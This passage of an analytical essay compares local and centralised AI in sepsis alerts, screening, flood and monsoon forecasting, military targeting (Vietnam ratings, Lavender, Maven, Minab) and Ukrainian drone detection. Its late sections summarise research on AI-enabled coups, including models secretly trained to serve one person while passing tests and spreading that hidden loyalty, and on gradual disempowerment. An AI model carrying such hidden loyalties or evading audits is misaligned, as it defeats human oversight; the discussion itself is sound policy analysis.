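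The Epic and TREWS sepsis systems differed in their training data, how they defined sepsis and how much support hospitals gave them. People often describe the contrast as one between a remote vendor and a team that listened to nurses, which is partly right.

### Retraining the model at each hospital

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 that each hospital can train on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients, and was higher at every site.

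Local training may not be the reason for this, because Epic changed other things too, including the type of model and the definition of sepsis. A model can also do well in a new place. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Duke University's Sepsis Watch at four sites of Summa Health, a community health system, to see whether the model would work away from Duke. It had AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.96 at those sites.

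The results for Epic's new version do show why each hospital has to choose its own alert level. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta had to set it at 37. Michigan would have caught fewer cases at Emory's setting, and Emory would have had more false alarms at Michigan's.

Even at the right setting, only 13 to 26% of flagged patients went on to develop sepsis, so staff would have to check four to eight patients to find one who did. The median correct alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. That could be enough to save lives, but Wong and colleagues didn't test whether fewer patients died. By August 2025, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

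### Breast screening in Sweden

A central model is easier to use where people already have a routine for acting on its output. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women who came for ordinary breast screening to one of two ways of reading their scans. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, a commercial model first scored each scan for risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones.

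Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (2025) that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings for the AI group. Swedish public bodies and a cancer charity funded the trial.

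Screening finds some cancers that would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't necessarily a benefit. A better test is how many cancers appear between screenings, because these include the ones that screening missed. The trial's 2026 results, in *The Lancet*, were 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. These results showed that the AI method was no worse, but the difference was too small to show that it was better.

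The tool at Penda had to change what a busy clinician was about to do, across hundreds of possible complaints, whereas the Swedish model only had to identify suspicious scans, which a radiologist was going to read anyway. Community health workers' situation is closer to the one at Penda, and they often have less training than clinical officers. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to record community health workers' consultations in two districts of Rwanda to find out how much a model might help them with referrals and treatment.

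### How a global flood model becomes a village warning

Flood forecasters have usually needed years of measurements from a river to predict its floods well, but many rivers in poorer countries have no gauge. Google's researchers trained one model on data from 5,680 gauges around the world so that it could learn how rainfall, terrain and soil affect rivers in general and predict floods on rivers without gauges.

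In *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested Google's flood model by withholding some gauges and treating those rivers as if nobody had ever measured them. The model's forecasts of extreme floods up to five days ahead were about as reliable as the same-day estimates of Europe's global flood system, or better. Four or five extra days is a lot of time to move cattle or stored grain. But Google tested its own model, and the result concerns only accuracy.

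A forecast of river flow also has to be turned into a warning. Someone has to work out the level at which the river overflows its banks, then use a map of ground heights to estimate which fields and houses will flood. If the map is older than the local embankment, the estimate may put the water on the wrong side of it. The alert then has to reach people in their own language, including those without a smartphone, and tell them where to go. A global model can forecast flow for thousands of rivers, but getting the alert to people takes someone in the village whom they trust.

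People may also need money to act on a warning. In July 2020, the World Food Programme used a flood forecast in Bangladesh to send about $53 each to poor households along the Jamuna river shortly before the water peaked. A United Nations emergency fund paid for the transfers. Pople, Hill and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, compared the recipients with similar households that the programme had failed to pay, mostly because of problems with their mobile-money accounts. Those who got the cash were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood.

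The Bangladesh case shows that an imperfect forecast can protect people if they can afford to act on it, but not what effect the warning would have had without the cash. The forecast came from older methods, so the case isn't evidence of how good Google's model is.

### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

The start of the monsoon is harder to forecast than a flood a few days away, and a farmer's income can depend on it. Seeds sown after a few early showers may die if the rain stops for weeks. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted AI-based forecasts to about 38 million farmers in parts of 13 states, up to four weeks before the rains.

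The forecasts combined Google's NeuralGCM and a model from the European weather centre with more than a century of Indian rainfall records. Here the local fitting changed the prediction itself. The global models simulate the atmosphere, and the Indian records help turn that simulation into a forecast of when steady rain will start in a farmer's area, which is what farmers want to know. That year the monsoon reached southern India early and then stalled for about three weeks, as the forecasts had predicted.

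In the ministry's phone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, 31 to 52% of farmers said they had changed their planting decisions. This is encouraging, and much better evidence than the number of messages sent. But the surveys had no comparison group of farmers without forecasts, and some farmers may have said yes to please a government caller. The surveys also didn't show whether the farmers who changed their plans earned more.

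Burlig, Jina and colleagues had tested an older, non-AI forecast more rigorously in *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (2024). They randomly divided 250 Indian villages into groups that received a forecast of the monsoon's start, an offer of insurance or neither. The trial showed that farmers act on a forecast they trust. Those who learned that the rains would be worse than they had expected planted less land, and those who learned that the rains would be better spent more on seed and other inputs.

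That makes accuracy more important. A farmer who plants early because of a bad forecast can lose a season's seed. The same system sends forecasts to 38 million people, so a year of bad forecasts would hurt many of them at once.

### On site or remote

AI Consult and most of the warning systems run on distant computers. A clinic might do better with a small model of its own, depending on accuracy, cost, privacy and what happens when the connection fails.

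Small models have improved enough that accuracy alone no longer rules them out. OpenAI tests its models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. GPT-4o, the model in both Penda studies, scored 32%. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its smaller open-weight model, which can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, scored 42.5%. The larger open-weight model scored 57.6% but needs a much more expensive machine. o3, then OpenAI's strongest hosted model for health, scored 59.8%.

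So a good laptop could have run a model that did better on this test than the one in the Kenyan trial. But the comparison comes from the company that made all four models and the test. The open models also reason at length before they answer, which could take far longer than three seconds on a laptop. Penda had chosen GPT-4o over slower reasoning models because late advice was useless to its clinicians.

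The remote model would probably cost clinics less than a local one. At 4 cents a patient, Penda's 400,000 annual visits would cost $16,000 a year, or about $1,000 per clinic. A $3,000 computer in each clinic that lasted three years would cost the same per year, before electricity, repairs or a technician. It would also have to be fast enough to keep up with consultations, since each visit in the 2025 study produced between seven and eight responses from the model. A large hospital could spread the cost of its own machine over many more patients.

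A local model protects privacy better, though perhaps by less than one would expect. Penda tells clinicians to keep names out of their notes. Its staff checked the notes for the 2025 study and found possible identifying details in about 5 of every 10,000. At that rate, 400,000 visits a year would produce around 200 such notes. Penda's trial removed identifiers before the notes went to the model, but no filter catches everything, and a rare disease in a small town can identify someone without a name. Running the model in the clinic avoids sending the notes out at all, but this protects patients only if the clinic can secure its own computer.

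Penda keeps a good deal of control even though OpenAI runs the model. Penda wrote the instructions, sets the alert levels and built the tool so that it can switch to another company's model. Korom and colleagues saw this as a way to adopt cheaper or better models later. After a switch, however, Penda would have to check the alerts again, since a new model might give red alerts in different cases.

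A local model has its clearest advantage when the internet goes down, but it wouldn't be enough on its own to keep AI Consult working. Penda's medical records are also in the cloud, so a model on a laptop couldn't access the notes during an outage. The clinic would also need a local copy of its records and a way to merge changes once the connection came back.

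## War: protecting civilians or destroying the enemy

In war, unlike in flood forecasting or sepsis detection, people try to defeat the system. The enemy hides, often among civilians, so an army with a very good system for finding targets can still kill the wrong people.

Armies argued about how to fight such an enemy long before they had AI. Under a population-centric strategy, an army protects civilians first and expects the enemy to weaken as people who feel safe stop feeding, hiding and joining them. Under an enemy-centric strategy, it tries to destroy enemy forces first and expects security to follow. The United States tried both in Vietnam, where planners used scores from a computer to help decide where to bomb. The data from that computer are some of the best evidence on which strategy works better.

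### Squads in the villages

Under the Combined Action Program, the US Marines sent squads of about a dozen men to live in villages alongside part-time local militia. West's *The Combined Action Platoon* describes nightly patrols of about five Marines and five farmers. By day the Marines ate and bartered with the villagers, who sometimes warned them of attacks. The squads almost never called in artillery or air strikes, because these would have hit the village where they lived.

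At the programme's peak, 2,200 Marines protected about 500,000 people, or roughly 227 people per Marine. West writes that none of the 209 villages with a squad returned to enemy control. However, he served in the programme and cites Wikipedia for this claim, so the claim is weaker evidence than his account of how the squads worked. More than 10% of the programme's Marines died, compared with about 6% in the Marines' combat battalions.

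The high command in Saigon wanted troops to find large enemy units in the mountains and destroy them. According to West, it dismissed the squads as "too manpower intensive and too slow in pacifying". It relied heavily on air power instead. According to Dell and Querubin's *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2017), American aircraft dropped more than twice the tonnage dropped in the Second World War, or about 500 pounds of explosives for each resident of South Vietnam.

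The squads worked locally to protect people, while commanders planned most air strikes centrally to attack the enemy. Because the two approaches differed in both where decisions were made and what they were meant to achieve, comparing them can't show which difference mattered more.

### An experiment created by rounding

Villages that the Americans bombed often had more insurgents than other villages. Bombing may have created insurgents, or planners may have chosen places where the insurgency was already growing. To help separate these explanations, Dell and Querubin used the Hamlet Evaluation System, which the United States and South Vietnam had set up in 1967 to track security in the countryside.

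At first, American advisers graded each hamlet (a small settlement within a village) from A to E based on their own impressions. From 1969, advisers and local officials answered 169 questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy, and a mainframe computer turned the answers into a rating.

The computer sorted most of the questions into 19 topics. For each topic, it started by treating a hamlet as equally likely to belong to any of five classes, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). It then updated these probabilities with Bayes's rule, using a table of how likely each answer would be in each class. The topic's score was

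5 × P(A) + 4 × P(B) + 3 × P(C) + 2 × P(D) + 1 × P(E)

If the probabilities were 60% for A, 30% for B and 10% for C, the score was 4.5, which the computer rounded up to 5. If they were 59%, 31% and 10%, the score was 4.49, which it rounded down to 4. The computer then combined the rounded scores two or three at a time. Two 5s made a 5, for example, but a 5 and a 4 made a 4, so a tiny difference in one topic could lower the rating of the whole hamlet.

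The probability tables were rather arbitrary. The designers surveyed field officers, whose estimates varied widely, then dropped the extreme answers and averaged the rest.

Planners saw only the final rating, which was one of several things they considered when allocating air strikes. Dell and Querubin used old data tapes and manuals to reconstruct the unrounded scores, and compared hamlets that had just missed a better rating with hamlets that had just got it. The two groups had been very similar beforehand. In the next quarter, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near inhabited areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for the hamlets just below a threshold, compared with an average of 28%. There was no such difference during a trial in 1969, when the computer calculated the scores but planners didn't receive them.

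Hamlets just below a threshold kept getting more strikes until the Americans withdrew, by an average of 4.4 points. If the rating affected hamlets only through bombing, then dividing the difference in an outcome by the difference in bombing gives the effect of a strike every month. Multiplying that by 0.26, the average share of months with strikes, gives the effect of an average amount of bombing compared with none:

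| Outcome | Average | Effect of average bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Village has an active guerrilla squad | 38% | +27 points |
| Insurgents' political network is active | 25% | +25 points |
| Insurgents attack in a given month | 16% | +9 points |
| Local government collects taxes | 70% | −25 points |
| Residents have access to a primary school | 88% | −16 points |
| Households active in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 points |

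These estimates are imprecise because the method multiplies a small difference by about six. The 95% range for guerrilla squads runs from about 5 to 49 points, and the ranges for attacks and civic groups just include zero. But most of the results are in the same direction, and the armed forces' records and opinion surveys show a similar pattern.

Bombing near villages seems to have strengthened the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents it was meant to destroy. The guerrilla squads consisted of local people, so their growth wasn't just due to fighters arriving from elsewhere. Many members had probably joined in anger after bombs hit civilians. Half the bombs dropped by one common type of bomber landed more than 447 feet from the target, far enough to miss a base and hit houses.

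The bombing also lowered a hamlet's next security rating, which made further bombing more likely. Officials had created the ratings to track people's safety, but the way planners used them put people in more danger. *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization* (2023) investigates whether officials could have built a better rating from the data they had at the time. A more accurate rating might have spared some hamlets, but planners would still have bombed those with low ratings.

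The results apply to hamlets that planners bombed because of a borderline rating. If planners had detailed intelligence about an important target, they would have bombed it whatever the rating, and those strikes may have worked better.

### The boundary between the Marines and the Army

Dell and Querubin also compare the two sides of a boundary between military regions in South Vietnam. The Marines commanded the northernmost region and the Army commanded the one next to it. The Marines put more emphasis on living among civilians, building schools and providing medical care, while the Army relied on heavy firepower and large raids. The boundary followed existing provincial borders, and insurgents had attacked both sides about equally before the Marines arrived.

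Among 302 hamlets within 25 km of the boundary, those on the Marines' side were 56 percentage points less likely to have an armed Viet Cong presence and 48 points less likely to be attacked. These differences are very large given that the average for each outcome was only about a third, so their exact size is unreliable. Schooling and health care were also better on the Marines' side. But the Viet Cong's political network was about equally active on both sides, and a combined measure of security showed no clear difference.

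People in the Marines' region were 16 percentage points more likely to say they liked Americans and 38 points more likely to call the American presence beneficial. They were also 14 points more likely to have full confidence in the South Vietnamese government's effectiveness. This evidence is weaker. The surveys covered only 13 hamlets within 25 km of the boundary, so Dell and Querubin had to include places up to 100 km away, where other regional differences could matter more. Some people may also have given the answers they thought the interviewers wanted.

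The comparison covers everything the two services did differently, so it can't isolate the effect of the village squads, which included only a small share of the Marines. For example, Marine officers could spend a full year in combat posts, while Army officers spent six months. The study also doesn't show that either strategy was better than staying out of the war.

### When protecting villages isn't enough

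The high command's objection about manpower is weaker than it sounds. Protecting all of South Vietnam's roughly 17 million people at the squads' ratio would have taken about 75,000 Marines, and the United States had over half a million troops there in 1969. But a squad with rifles can't stop a division, so many of the other troops would still have had to keep large enemy units away. The squads would also have had to stay for years, with a high death rate, while voters at home lost patience.

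War on the Rocks describes how North Vietnam conquered South Vietnam in 1975 with a conventional offensive, two years after American forces had left. West argues that artillery, armour and massed infantry caused the defeat, rather than a revolt in the villages. If he is right, South Vietnam would have fallen even if the squads had succeeded completely. He also concedes that the programme wouldn't have worked in Iraq or Afghanistan, where isolated villages didn't accept American outsiders.

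Some enemy-centric campaigns have won. Sri Lanka's army destroyed the Tamil Tigers in 2009 after 26 years of war. A United Nations panel later said that as many as 40,000 civilians may have died in the final months, an estimate the government rejected. Dell and Querubin also cite Jason Lyall's study of Russian shelling in Chechnya, which found that insurgent attacks fell substantially in shelled villages. Lyall treats the shelling as nearly random, partly because the soldiers firing the guns were often drunk.

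Violence against civilians doesn't always produce more insurgents. The Tamil Tigers were trapped on a shrinking strip of coast, whereas the Viet Cong had North Vietnam's support, which may help explain why the results differed. Even when a campaign reduces insurgent attacks, it can kill more civilians than it saves.

An army can also try to target individuals rather than whole villages. In Vietnam, the Phoenix Program kept a national database of suspected members of the insurgency. *Understanding Civil War Violence through Military Intelligence* (2015) finds that most of the suspects the program dealt with were low-priority targets, and attributes this to how hard it was to tell rebels from neutral civilians. Armies that use AI to make such lists have the same difficulty.

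### Israel's target lists in Gaza

The most detailed allegations about AI targeting come from Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Another system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to attack. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

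If these figures are right, about 3,700 people on the list didn't belong there. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have approved all 37,000 in 26 eight-hour days. The officers also said that, early in the war, the army allowed strikes on a single junior militant that were expected to kill 15 to 20 civilians. Under such a rule, an army would kill many civilians even if its list had no errors.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders haven't been able to inspect the system or the records of individual strikes. The officers' accounts are hard to dismiss because several of them are similar, but the error rate and review times remain allegations.

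In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of that May, when Gaza's health authorities had counted about 53,000 deaths. That would make named fighters 17% of the dead. The true share of fighters could be higher, because the list left out those Israel couldn't name. The Israeli military said the figures were incorrect. The database doesn't show how many civilians died because of an AI system's mistake and how many died because commanders accepted the risk of killing them.

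### Maven from Somalia to Iran

Project Maven, the US military's main AI targeting programme, began in 2017. Its software recognises objects in drone video and satellite images and combines them with other intelligence on one map. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

His evidence comes from Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, compared alleged American strikes in the two years before and after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures from Shabibi's article:

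| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from the rise in the number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. Each strike also killed more civilians on average, but President Trump had loosened the rules for attacks in part of Somalia shortly before Maven arrived. We can't tell from these figures whether Maven contributed to the harm or prevented some of it.

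A system can detect something correctly and still contribute to a disaster. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and took off a third man's arm. The survivor, Barakat, said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

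Outsiders often don't know whether AI played a part in a strike. According to Press.lv's *Проект Maven*, the military acknowledged that a 2024 strike in Iraq had probably killed a 20-year-old student. An official had said that the military used Maven to help choose targets that night, but the military later said it couldn't tell whether it had used Maven for that strike. Nobody can measure Maven's effect on civilians without a record of which strikes used it.

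By the time of the 2026 war with Iran, Maven also ranked targets and recommended weapons, and included Anthropic's Claude. The US military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* reports that the administration put the total at 11,000 after a month. Palantir, which runs Maven, says one person planned about 2,000 targets in two weeks, whereas planning 1,000 targets in the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months. Even working 12 hours a day, that person would have had about five minutes per target. Palantir has an interest in impressive figures because it sells the system, but these figures would worry anyone who relies on human review.

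Military Times also reports, citing Defense Department data, that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time in a comparison that Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024. The software may have improved since.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials said at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12. Over 120 members of Congress asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target, and in late March they were still waiting for an official explanation.

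The evidence so far points to an outdated database. The school stood on land that had once been inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An American analyst recorded changes there in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays an investigation by the Los Angeles Times. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the database, didn't directly address these faults and described its analysts' work as thorough.

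Former military officials quoted in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) said that people had made the error. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, while the compound was on a list that staff had compiled over decades. Software that compared old and new satellite images might have caught the change, as might an internet search, since the school had its own website.

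Residents of Minab knew about the school, but the people choosing targets apparently didn't. This was the kind of local knowledge Hayek had in mind. The United States had no squad living there to ask, so a central system that checked targets against public maps and websites could have protected the children better than anything local the Americans had.

Faster targeting can cancel out gains in accuracy. An air force that strikes 1,000 targets with a 1% error rate hits ten wrong places. If better software halves the error rate but lets the air force strike 11,000 targets, it hits 55. Supporters of AI targeting can reply that faster strikes may save lives overall by ending a war sooner. That could be true of some wars, but the number of targets hit is not evidence for it.

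### Ukraine's acoustic sensors

Ukraine has used AI on a large scale to protect people from attack. Radar can miss drones that fly low behind hills and buildings, but their engines are loud. So in 2022, Ukrainians began putting smartphones and microphones along the routes that Russian drones were likely to take. The network, Sky Fortress, has grown to at least 14,000 sensors costing less than $1,000 each, according to *Есть чему научиться у врага*, an article on the Russian military site Topwar.ru.

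Centrum.cz's *Ukrajinská obrana drony také poslouchá. Zvook hledá jejich zvukovou stopu pomocí mikrofonů* describes Zvook, a related Ukrainian network. Its stations cost about $500 and sit on phone masts, roofs and hills. A small computer at each station uses machine learning to distinguish a drone's engine from traffic, wind and barking dogs. When several stations pick up the same sound at slightly different times, a central system calculates the drone's direction, height and speed. It sends these to commanders and to the tablets of mobile gun teams.

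At $1,000 each, 14,000 sensors would cost $14 million, about as much as three or four Patriot interceptor missiles. That total excludes communications, maintenance, and the guns and crews that shoot the drones down. The sensors emit no signals that would help Russia locate them, and losing a few does little harm to the network.

However, sound takes about 15 seconds to travel 5 km. In that time, a propeller drone flying at 180 km/h moves about 700 metres and a cruise missile about 3.5 km, so the sensors give much less useful warning of missiles and of the jet-powered drones that Russia has started to use. Wind and rain also reduce the sensors' range.

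The published results are encouraging but limited. General James Hecker, who then commanded US air forces in Europe, said in 2024 that gun teams using the network had shot down 80 of 84 drones in one attack, though that night may have been unusually successful. Topwar.ru cites a Ukrainian claim that acoustic sensors detect 20% of airborne objects. Even that share would be valuable if radar missed most of those objects, but the site doesn't report how many it missed. Nobody has published an estimate of how many lives the sensors have saved.

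Other countries think the idea is promising. Lithuania signed a contract for Sky Fortress in the summer of 2026 and has since deployed it, according to Cazalet's *A closer look at Lithuania's Sky Fortress acoustic drone detector system* (2026). 24tv.ua's *Литва тестирует украинскую систему SkyFortress для охоты на дроны* describes this as a pilot to test how well the system detects and identifies low-flying drones.

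Ukraine spread out the network's cheap, replaceable sensors and centralised the mapping, which benefits from having all the data. A lone microphone can warn the people nearby, but a gun team 20 km away needs the shared map. Sky Map, from the developers of Sky Fortress, combines radar with more than 10,000 acoustic sensors, natoaktual.cz reports.

### Headquarters or the front line

Military experts disagree about who should have the best AI. In Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap*, Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, sees a coherent case for an all-powerful theatre commander. Headquarters can collect data from an entire war, run larger models than a soldier can carry, and coordinate missiles and cyberattacks launched thousands of miles apart. The first day of the Iran war showed how many targets a military can hit when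 such a system works.

But Kaushal thinks this kind of system is fragile against an enemy that can fight back. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, says a large command post on the front in Ukraine survives for only minutes. Even a headquarters deep underground depends on hundreds or thousands of links to its units, and an enemy can jam, hack or destroy those links. A unit with its own model can keep working when it loses contact with headquarters.

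One company has already tested image-recognition software on a laptop in a pickup truck, with satellite pictures arriving over Starlink. AI could also do much of the planning that now takes a large staff, making a forward command post small enough to hide. Kott expects a mixture of local and central control, because two soldiers with a drone can decide for themselves what to hit, but a combined missile and cyber attack needs a higher command.

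Culture may matter as much as equipment. China's military writes about giving junior officers more authority but doubts that they can cope with uncertainty, and the Communist Party keeps close political control. Western armies delegate more, at least in principle. Dean Cheng, a China specialist, warns against assuming that authoritarian armies can't innovate, since Nazi Germany's did. All of this is expert opinion from 2024 rather than a test of one arrangement against the other.

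Moving AI to the front wouldn't necessarily protect civilians. A soldier near a village may see children whom headquarters can't see. But the soldier may also be frightened, tired and without a lawyer to consult. The front-line software also makes mistakes. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

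### Where the comparison with civilian AI fails

The village squads and the bombing are imperfect models for local and central AI. The bombing backfired partly because it killed people's relatives and destroyed their homes. A company that keeps a frontier model on its own servers to find software flaws or forecast floods creates no such grievance.

The squads also depended on a trust that software can't copy. Villagers talked to the Marines because the Marines had spent months beside them and shared the danger. A technician who regularly visits a water utility may earn similar trust, but a model won't earn it just by running on the utility's laptop. Software can, however, spread much faster than trained soldiers, so the complaint that local protection is too slow and takes too many people applies far more to technicians than to a free model or an automatic update.

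Local protection could work better in peacetime than it did in Vietnam, because a clinic's nurses and a town's water operators usually already have their neighbours' trust. The Marines were foreigners supporting a government that many Vietnamese considered illegitimate.

The evidence is weakest on the largest claim about concentrated AI, that it could give its holder a decisive strategic advantage. Dell and Querubin note that their study can't show what would have happened if the United States had used nuclear weapons. A decisive strategic advantage would likewise far exceed the one American forces had in Vietnam, and its holder might be able to disarm a rival state without occupying any villages. The evidence from Vietnam would become relevant again if the holder then had to govern that state's people.

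## Concentrated power and shared failures

A government that could overpower every rival state could also overpower its own citizens. Soldiers, police and officials can refuse orders, which has so far limited what governments can do to their citizens.

In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers still got into the building and voted within hours to end martial law. Four months later, the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office and partly credited the vote to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

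### Coups without soldiers who can refuse

Anyone who wants to seize power illegally needs people to fight, gather intelligence, run ministries and keep the electricity on, and those people can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection by doing the work instead.

If a plot needs *n* people and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 95% for five people and under 1% for 500. Real plotters choose people they trust, and a single refusal rarely stops a coup, so these numbers are only an illustration. But a plot becomes much safer for its leaders if AI can do the work of 495 of those 500 people.

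A head of state could insist that military AI follow his personal orders rather than the law, perhaps arguing that any delay would be dangerous in a war. A company's chief executive, or an engineer with enough access, could secretly train a model to serve him but behave normally in tests. If that model then helped to build its successors, it could pass on the hidden loyalty. An army that bought those successors would be giving weapons to systems that secretly served someone else. A small group could also keep the strongest model for itself and run thousands of copies to plan, persuade and break into computers.

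Armies still need people to maintain and fuel drones and to control the streets. But a leader could replace them gradually, perhaps starting with planners. If Palantir is right that one person planned about 2,000 targets in two weeks during the war with Iran, far fewer people now see a target list early enough to object to it.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. Outside auditors would check models for hidden loyalties, and security rules would stop even senior staff from altering a model alone. Armies would divide control of their AI so that nobody commanded enough of it to take over. Several independent bodies would have access to the strongest capabilities, so a president or chief executive couldn't monopolise them.

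A well-trained AI might refuse orders more reliably than a frightened conscript, since every copy would refuse. But anyone who found a way around the training would control all the copies. Nobody has shown that auditors can reliably find a loyalty that a skilled engineer has hidden in an AI. In an emergency, a government may also demand a version that never refuses.

### Whether a state can restrain the companies

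Many of these dangers come from private companies, which a state can restrain. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that governments need to know much more about private laboratories and have much more control over them. He thinks full nationalisation is unlikely for now, but suggests partnerships in which companies do the most advanced work under secure government supervision and sell safe products based on it.

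Bengio wants checks on governments too, including some that would prevent a "self-coup", in which a sitting leader seizes powers the law doesn't give him. One of his ideas is a network of non-profit laboratories in different countries, each answering to several governments. He admits that such institutions could take years to create, and that when he wrote, nobody had a reliable way to verify that countries were complying with an AI treaty.

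Governments can act quickly against a company. The American export controls of June 2026, for example, led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for everyone. Companies also depend on the state for courts, permits and electricity. A company has much less power to restrain a government. If it refuses to supply a model, the government can usually find another supplier or try to compel the company. State control is therefore a good way to restrain an ambitious chief executive, but it offers little protection against an ambitious president.

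### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could also lose control without anyone plotting against them. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, and partly because people vote and choose what to buy. In the United States, pay for labour equals about 60% of national output, and consumer spending equals about 70%. If AI did most of the work, wages would largely disappear, and companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

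A government depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and police, and officials who apply the law with some discretion. If most of its revenue came from AI companies' profits and AI did most of its policing, it would lose much less by ignoring the public. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and have less need to listen to taxpayers. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly follow AI advice that neither they nor the voters could check.

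In the milder version of this future, people live comfortably on investments or state benefits but decide very little. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Losses in one area also make losses in others more likely. For example, a company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of that profit lobbying against limits on replacing them.

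Spreading AI among many owners wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the pressure comes from competition. A thousand small companies that each replace their staff to keep up with the others could displace as many people as one giant company. What people use the AI for may matter more than how many owners it has. Penda, for example, still needs clinical officers because its AI Consult leaves every decision to them.

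The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account depicts society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that speeds up the loss of control, but Jedlička thinks they leave out feedback that would slow it, such as organised resistance. People's beliefs about AI could also change what happens, just as depositors who believe a sound bank is about to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Jedlička therefore expects sudden turns and reversals, and thinks the expectation of superintelligence could cause a major social conflict before anyone builds it.

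He is probably right that people will resist, but Kulveit and colleagues consider this and worry that resistance will weaken as AI takes over more work. A general strike by people who do most of a country's work can stop the country, but a government could probably wait out a strike by people who did 5% of it. Much therefore depends on whether people object early. A future with a major social conflict also isn't obviously safer than a gradual decline.

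### How separate and shared systems fail

Concentration can also hurt people through technical failures, even when nobody is seeking power. Suppose 1,000 clinics each have their own system, which fails independently on 1% of days. On a typical day about 10 clinics have a failure, and on about 96% of days between 4 and 16 do. If all 1,000 clinics instead rely on one service with the same reliability, the average is still 10, but every clinic has a failure on 1% of days and none does on the rest.

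As with the 100 towns and their water systems, neighbours can help if only a few clinics close at once. If the region's hospitals could take the patients of up to 50 closed clinics, they would have enough room practically every day for centuries with separate systems, but with the shared service, the patients of 950 clinics would have nowhere to go on three or four days a year.

Real arrangements vary in reliability and in how many clinics depend on each service:

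| Arrangement | Average number of clinics down | Days a year with at least half down |
|---|---|---|
| Separate systems, each down on 1% of days | 10 | practically none |
| One shared service, down on 1% of days | 10 | 3.7 |
| One shared service, down on 0.1% of days | 1 | 0.4 |
| Two independent services with 500 clinics each, both down on 1% of days | 10 | 7.3 |
| One shared service, down on 1% of days, and separate backups that work 90% of the time | 1 | practically none |

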